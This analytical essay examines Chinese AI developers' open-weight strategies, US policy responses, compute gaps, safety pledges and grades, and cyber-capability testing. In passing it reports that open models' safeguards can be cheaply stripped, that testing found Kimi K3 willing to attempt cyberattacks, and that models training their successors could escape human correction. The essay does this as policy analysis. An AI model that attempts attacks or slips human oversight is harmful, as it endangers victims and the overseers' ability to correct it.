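Liang has defended open weights since DeepSeek began. In 2023 he said he wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply, and did not want a few companies to monopolise the technology. By 2024 he was also arguing that secrecy offers weak protection, because OpenAI's closed models had not stopped others from catching up. So he preferred to rely on a team that could keep inventing things. Publishing helped him keep that team, because researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work.

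机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports Liang Wenfeng as saying that if AI comes to make up 10% of GDP, history will abandon anyone who tries to keep that wealth to themselves. He also promised that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself.

Releasing an open model risks lost revenue, since anyone can download it and sell access for less than its developer charges. Liang argues that low prices protect DeepSeek from this. DeepSeek sets its API price to recover its hardware costs in ten months, which he equates with a sixfold profit. A company less skilled at running the model might spend 20 times as much as DeepSeek to serve it. That company would lose money matching DeepSeek's price, but could easily undercut it if DeepSeek sought a hundredfold profit. Liang told investors that his only worry was whether outsiders could get the model running at all,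 according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

The sixfold profit is roughly consistent with figures DeepSeek published in February 2025, which put the profit on R1's API at 545%, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The figure of 20 is weaker, because it looks like an illustration rather than a measurement. A cloud company with better chips and good engineers might get its costs close to DeepSeek's, especially since DeepSeek publishes papers about its methods. Liang's argument also doesn't apply well to the other start-ups, because outsiders may be able to run those companies' models about as cheaply as the companies themselves can.

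Liang told the investors that Zhipu's openness felt forced, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start. He has an interest in saying so, but all six tigers have kept important models closed at some point. Baichuan and 01.AI started with open models in 2023, then closed their flagships in 2024. That year Zhipu also kept its main GLM-4 model closed, and StepFun did the same with Step-2. MiniMax didn't publish the weights of a large language model until January 2025, a few days before DeepSeek released R1.

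Moonshot reversed its position on open models most completely. Early in 2024 Yang told Tencent News that a company with a leading model would probably be wrong to open it, and that companies that were behind were more likely to do so. By July 2025 Moonshot had released Kimi K2 as an open model. By Yang's earlier reasoning, this suggested that Moonshot was behind, but R1 may simply have changed what customers and researchers expected. Zhipu became somewhat less open in early 2026, when it initially kept some new models closed. Of the seven companies, only DeepSeek has published the weights of all its main models.

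Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and another House committee estimate that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Moonshot has tried to limit such misuse by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The arguments from pride, adoption and access don't answer this objection to openness, because they apply equally to publishing a dangerous model.

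### The American debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within days there were reports that the Trump administration was again weighing limits on Chinese models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that a ban would be very hard to enforce because people can download open weights and run them privately. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios, officials were considering milder measures, such as procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings.

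Moonshot published K3's weights anyway, on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that its 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open-weight model to date, and that US developers could use and modify it like anyone else.

Congress then took up narrower measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October two representatives introduced another, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that a Senate defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI and other developers, or modified versions of them. Neither of these two restrictions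 was law in mid-October, and there was no general ban on Chinese models.

The Senate's list includes 01.AI, which had stopped pretraining more than a year earlier, but omits StepFun, which was still pretraining. A procurement ban could still have effects well beyond the government, because a software company that wants federal customers might drop Chinese models from all its products to avoid the expense of maintaining two versions.

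The House committees urge caution for a different reason, which is that the models may not stay free. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Even if Liang promises never to close DeepSeek's models, the Chinese government could stop him from publishing the next one. That would not affect the models people have already downloaded.

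### How far behind, and why?

Liang has changed his explanation of China's lag. In 2024 he said the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China could not remain a follower forever. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the international leaders to get the same result. He attributed half of this disadvantage to less efficient models and training, and half to less efficient use of data.

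In 2026 he emphasised chips. He said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and was 12 to 18 months behind the United States with about a twentieth of the computing power. He attributed even the gap in talent to resources, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. At the time of R1, however, the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had over 50,000 chips of that generation. Either Patel's estimate was too high or the figure in the transcript is incomplete.

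The general claim is well supported. At the January conference Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said America might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He added that American laboratories use much of theirs for new research, while Qwen used most of its own just to serve customers.

But Liang's other answers to investors suggest that chips are only part of the problem. He said that in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful product, the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and Chinese companies had worked on it seriously for only about six months. He thought they could largely solve this within a year, and that neither money nor chips determined how fast they could do so.

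The House committees explain China's progress differently. They conclude that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities, a practice known as distillation. If much of the progress came this way, American companies could slow it by making distillation harder. Anthropic said in October that new defences had reduced by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. The performance of Chinese models over the next year should give some idea of how much they relied on distillation.

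Tang's forecasts have changed more than Liang's. In January he warned that the gap with America might be widening, because the best American models were closed and Chinese developers were celebrating their success among open ones. In June Elon Musk guessed that China would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Shen notes in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had just come second to Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see.

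One good ranking is weak evidence for such a change of mind, and by June Tang's company had shareholders to impress. Still, his new view was not absurd. The House report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lag in cyberattack capability was much shorter than Liang's 12 to 18 months. Across general abilities, no Chinese model had clearly matched the best American ones by early December.

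Lee's view of the race has changed several times. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* argued that the age of discovery in AI was giving way to an age of implementation, which would favour China because of its data and hard-driving entrepreneurs. ChatGPT was evidence against this argument, since it came from the kind of research breakthrough he had expected to matter less. In March 2025 he told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, but that the gap had shrunk to about three months in some core technologies and China led in a few areas. By that autumn he put America ahead in business software and China ahead in robots and other hardware.

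Zhang Peng's view is closer to Lee's earlier one. He says America concentrates its capital on reaching the frontier, while China tries to make each stage of progress useful across the economy. Liang has argued for years against accepting this division of labour.

### Liang becomes a national figure

R1 quickly made Liang a symbol of Chinese technology. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released it, he attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang heard opinions on the government's annual work report. On 17 February he joined Xi Jinping's symposium for leading entrepreneurs, alongside Huawei's Ren Zhengfei and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

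ChinaTalk thinks Liang has since settled somewhat into the role of national champion, noting that he speaks of a "historic mission" to end China's dependence on foreign chips. Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If the transcript is accurate, the remark about noncompliant chips is a strikingly casual reference to getting around export controls. His wish to support Chinese hardware fits his complaint in 2024 that the country's chip makers lacked a technical community around them.

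Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that the United States had so far held off adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Zhipu has been on that list since January 2025.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had to earn its own money because the government "won't give me a single cent". He was explaining why the company couldn't be a pure research laboratory like the old Bell Labs, and he most likely meant that nobody would rescue it if it ran out of money. His words soon stopped being literally true, as the state's AI fund supplied about 2% of the first funding round and two state-controlled telecoms companies joined the second, though all three received shares in return. It is unclear whether Beijing would let its best-known AI company fail.

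## The founders on risk, safety pledges and regulation

Liang spent almost four hours with investors in May 2026, and according to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up. This was partly because the investors had come to ask about money and chips. But Liang had an obvious opening to raise the subject when he told them that he expects models to develop their own successors. Many safety researchers worry that if this happens, people may lose the ability to check or correct what the models are doing.

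Liang's public silence is weaker evidence of what he thinks. He rarely gives interviews, and Beijing has told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, according to a Reuters report cited in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses the index to grade AI companies on safety twice a year.

### Jobs, weapons and superintelligence

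DeepSeek's bluntest public warning came from Chen Deli, one of its researchers, at a state-backed technology conference in November 2025. Chen said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its overall effect on society. He said AI would eventually free people from work completely, which might sound good but "will actually shake society to its core". That would be a problem even if people kept full control of AI. Chen is an employee, and Liang may not share his pessimism.

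Kai-Fu Lee had raised a similar concern much earlier. In *AI Superpowers* he estimated that within 10 to 20 years AI would be technically able to do 40–50% of American jobs. He wanted governments to pay a stipend to people who did care work, community service or further study. In *AI 2041* he also warned about autonomous weapons, a danger that, like job loss, does not depend on AGI. He described them as a third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and discussed requiring a human decision before a weapon kills, banning such weapons, or regulating them.

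Zhipu's two leaders have said the most about the risk that people could lose control of AI. When Zhipu signed an international safety pledge in May 2024, Zhang Peng said that developers of AGI had a "crucial responsibility" to make it safe and align it with human values. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. By June 2026 he was the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index who had signed it.

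Tang Jie's July 2026 letter to staff put "extreme safety governance" among Zhipu's four technical priorities, alongside models that train themselves, according to TechNode. So Tang wants safety research to advance together with more powerful AI, while the statement Zhang signed would delay superintelligence until the safety research succeeds. Zhang's signature doesn't bind Zhipu, and Tang's letter is the better guide to what its researchers will work on.

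Tang named mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out how a model reaches its answers, as a major direction for the safety work. Developers can look up all of a model's billions of parameters, but they can't tell from those numbers alone why it gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, then alter them to see whether the answer changes. If the method worked well enough, a developer could catch a model that behaves acceptably in tests for the wrong reasons.

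Interpretability may not work well enough in time. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to more practical goals. One of the experts who graded companies for the index also objected that "detection is not prevention", meaning that a developer may find a dangerous tendency without knowing how to remove it. It is reasonable for Zhipu to fund interpretability, but doing so doesn't amount to a plan for controlling models that train themselves.

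The index rates only Zhipu and DeepSeek among the seven companies, so its record of leaders' statements does not show what Yang, Yan, Jiang or Wang think about extreme risks. What their companies have signed and released allows a partial comparison.

### Two sets of pledges

In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments after the summit where companies first agreed to them. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each of the 16 original signatories promised to publish a safety framework explaining which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework would also define when a severe risk becomes intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

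Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original list, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for signatories to publish their frameworks.

None of the three met that deadline. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the summer of 2025, found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul pledges. Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026. 01.AI has a partial excuse, because it had stopped pretraining by March 2025 and may never have had another frontier model to write a framework for. Zhipu and MiniMax, however, kept releasing more powerful models.

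Like Zhipu, the French company Mistral signed in Seoul but has not published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have frameworks, but each has weakened an earlier promise to pause if its models became too dangerous. Outsiders could see this by comparing the old and new written promises, but Zhipu has given them nothing similar to check.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published its own pledges in December 2024. Under the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promise to:

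- appoint a leader and a team to manage safety risks
- test models before release, including with "red teams" that try to make them misbehave
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the hardware and software that their models run on
- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries
- research the risks of new applications such as agents and robots

DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were among the first 17 signatories. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan were not on the list. An English translation of it calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and 01.AI "Zero One Everything".

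| Company | Seoul commitments, by February 2025 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | Signed | D- (0.88) |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Signed | Not rated |
| 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | Signed | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | F (0.47) |
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not a first signatory | Not rated |
| StepFun | Not signed | Not a first signatory | Not rated |
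| Baichuan | Not signed | Not a first signatory | Not rated |

The two texts have a lot in common, and Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese one (*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). The Chinese text has more on securing data and infrastructure, and it calls for "appropriate safety measures" when companies release open models, which matters a great deal for DeepSeek. But it lacks the main idea of the Seoul commitments, a limit that a company sets in advance and promises not to cross. Its closest equivalent is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but a company doesn't have to stop if a model fails to meet one. DeepSeek could therefore keep all six commitments without naming any danger that would make it hold back a model.

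But a Chinese company may take the AIIA commitments more seriously than a pledge it made at a foreign summit. China's industry ministry guides the AIIA, and Singer notes that recommendations from its working groups in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may be preparing for requirements it expects to become law.

Companies renewed the AIIA commitments in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. It is unclear whether DeepSeek took part. AI Frontiers calls it conspicuously absent, while the Future of Life Institute lists it under the July 2025 version. The institute may have assumed that the December signatures carried over.

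### Grades for Zhipu and DeepSeek

In the July 2026 index, Zhipu received a D- and DeepSeek an F. Both had received a D the previous winter. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and protection for whistle-blowers. They used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey they sent to each company. Zhipu answered the survey, but DeepSeek didn't. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

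Zhipu and DeepSeek both got an F for existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. So did Meta, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral, and no company did better than a D+. Zhipu's lead over DeepSeek came mostly from other areas. Zhipu got a C- for current harms, against DeepSeek's D-, and the experts gave it a little credit for having a dedicated safety team.

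Awkwardly, two of the index's indicators concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement that Zhang signed. Both favour Zhipu, but they probably made little difference to the overall result, since they fall under information sharing, where Zhipu got a D and DeepSeek a D-.

Its dependence on what companies disclose is a bigger limitation. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does. This could be particularly unfair to Chinese companies, which may report to a regulator what an American company would put on its website, though the experts received a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this.

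However, the Chinese system doesn't seem to stop developers from publishing safety frameworks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published one in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. They also released tests of how dangerous various Chinese and foreign models were. Zhipu and DeepSeek could presumably do the same. The D- and F are therefore decent evidence that the two companies tell the public little about extreme risks, but weaker evidence about what they do internally.

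The index did not assess the other five companies, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI, so it provides no evidence about them. The institute chose companies partly from a public ranking of models in April 2026 and partly to represent different regions. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

### Moonshot trims a model's hacking skills

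Moonshot has the most interesting record of the five, because in October 2026 it deliberately made a model worse at something dangerous.

Hacking has become the most immediate risk from open models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to Import AI (2026). For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An American company that withholds a dangerous capability may therefore gain only about half a year before anyone can download something similar.

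The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

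The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3 was therefore less capable at hacking than the American models, but more likely to attempt it than their public versions. The testers published these findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released K3's weights four days later.

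Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding material. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5%.

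This is harder to get around than teaching a model to refuse, because a model that never learned a skill has less for users to extract. Someone with enough hacking data and computing power could still teach the model that skill afterwards.

The cut was also modest. K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the new model's improvement over K3, and the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than K3.

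Moonshot's aim allows this because it sets the limit by what other models can already do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Kimi would have beaten that score without the filtering, but did not with it. But if each developer promises only to stay behind the leader, the limit rises whenever the leader releases something better. A developer that makes no such promise, which may include DeepSeek, can raise the limit for everyone else.

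Moonshot also had political reasons for caution. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and American officials were discussing the security risks of Chinese models. These reasons don't make the filtering less useful. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of the filtering unusually frank for a launch post, but the account describes only one decision about one model. With a safety framework, Moonshot would have set the limit in advance, and outsiders would have known what to expect from the next release.

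### Rules that the companies can't decline

Chinese law applies to all seven companies, whatever safety pledges they have signed. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company that offers a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public generally has to assess its security and register it with the authorities. It must also label AI-generated content and, if the service produces illegal output, remove it, retrain the model where necessary and report the incident. Moonshot's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) records that the company registered Kimi as a generative AI service in November 2023 and one of its language-model algorithms separately in June 2024.

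The authorities can enforce these rules by suspending a service, removing it from app stores or imposing fines, which under some laws reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. MiniMax learned this early from the trouble over its first app, Glow.

A national standard, which DeepSeek helped to draft, explains how to carry out the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have complied with the binding rules. It covers the safety of the training data and of the model's answers, focusing on political and other illegal content, discrimination, violations of people's rights and unreliable information. It doesn't mention frontier risks, so a model that reliably refuses forbidden political questions could pass even if it was also very good at hacking into banks' computer systems.

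The government has begun to consider the larger dangers. In September 2025 it published a framework under which developers should "strictly prevent" any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, but this is guidance and carries no penalties. In October 2026 officials proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. The proposal was still open for public comment when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. If the final version covers downloadable weights, it could affect open models far more than any of the voluntary pledges.

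The safety index criticises Zhipu and DeepSeek for leaving extreme risks to the government. One of its experts calls this "complete passivity". As of June 2026, though, China had no binding national rule that dealt explicitly with those risks, so a company that waited for instructions would have received few.

Another gap in the registration rules is that they exempt models a company develops but does not offer to the public. Liang wants DeepSeek's own researchers to benefit from each new model first. If a model became dangerous at that stage, DeepSeek might not yet have had to register it.
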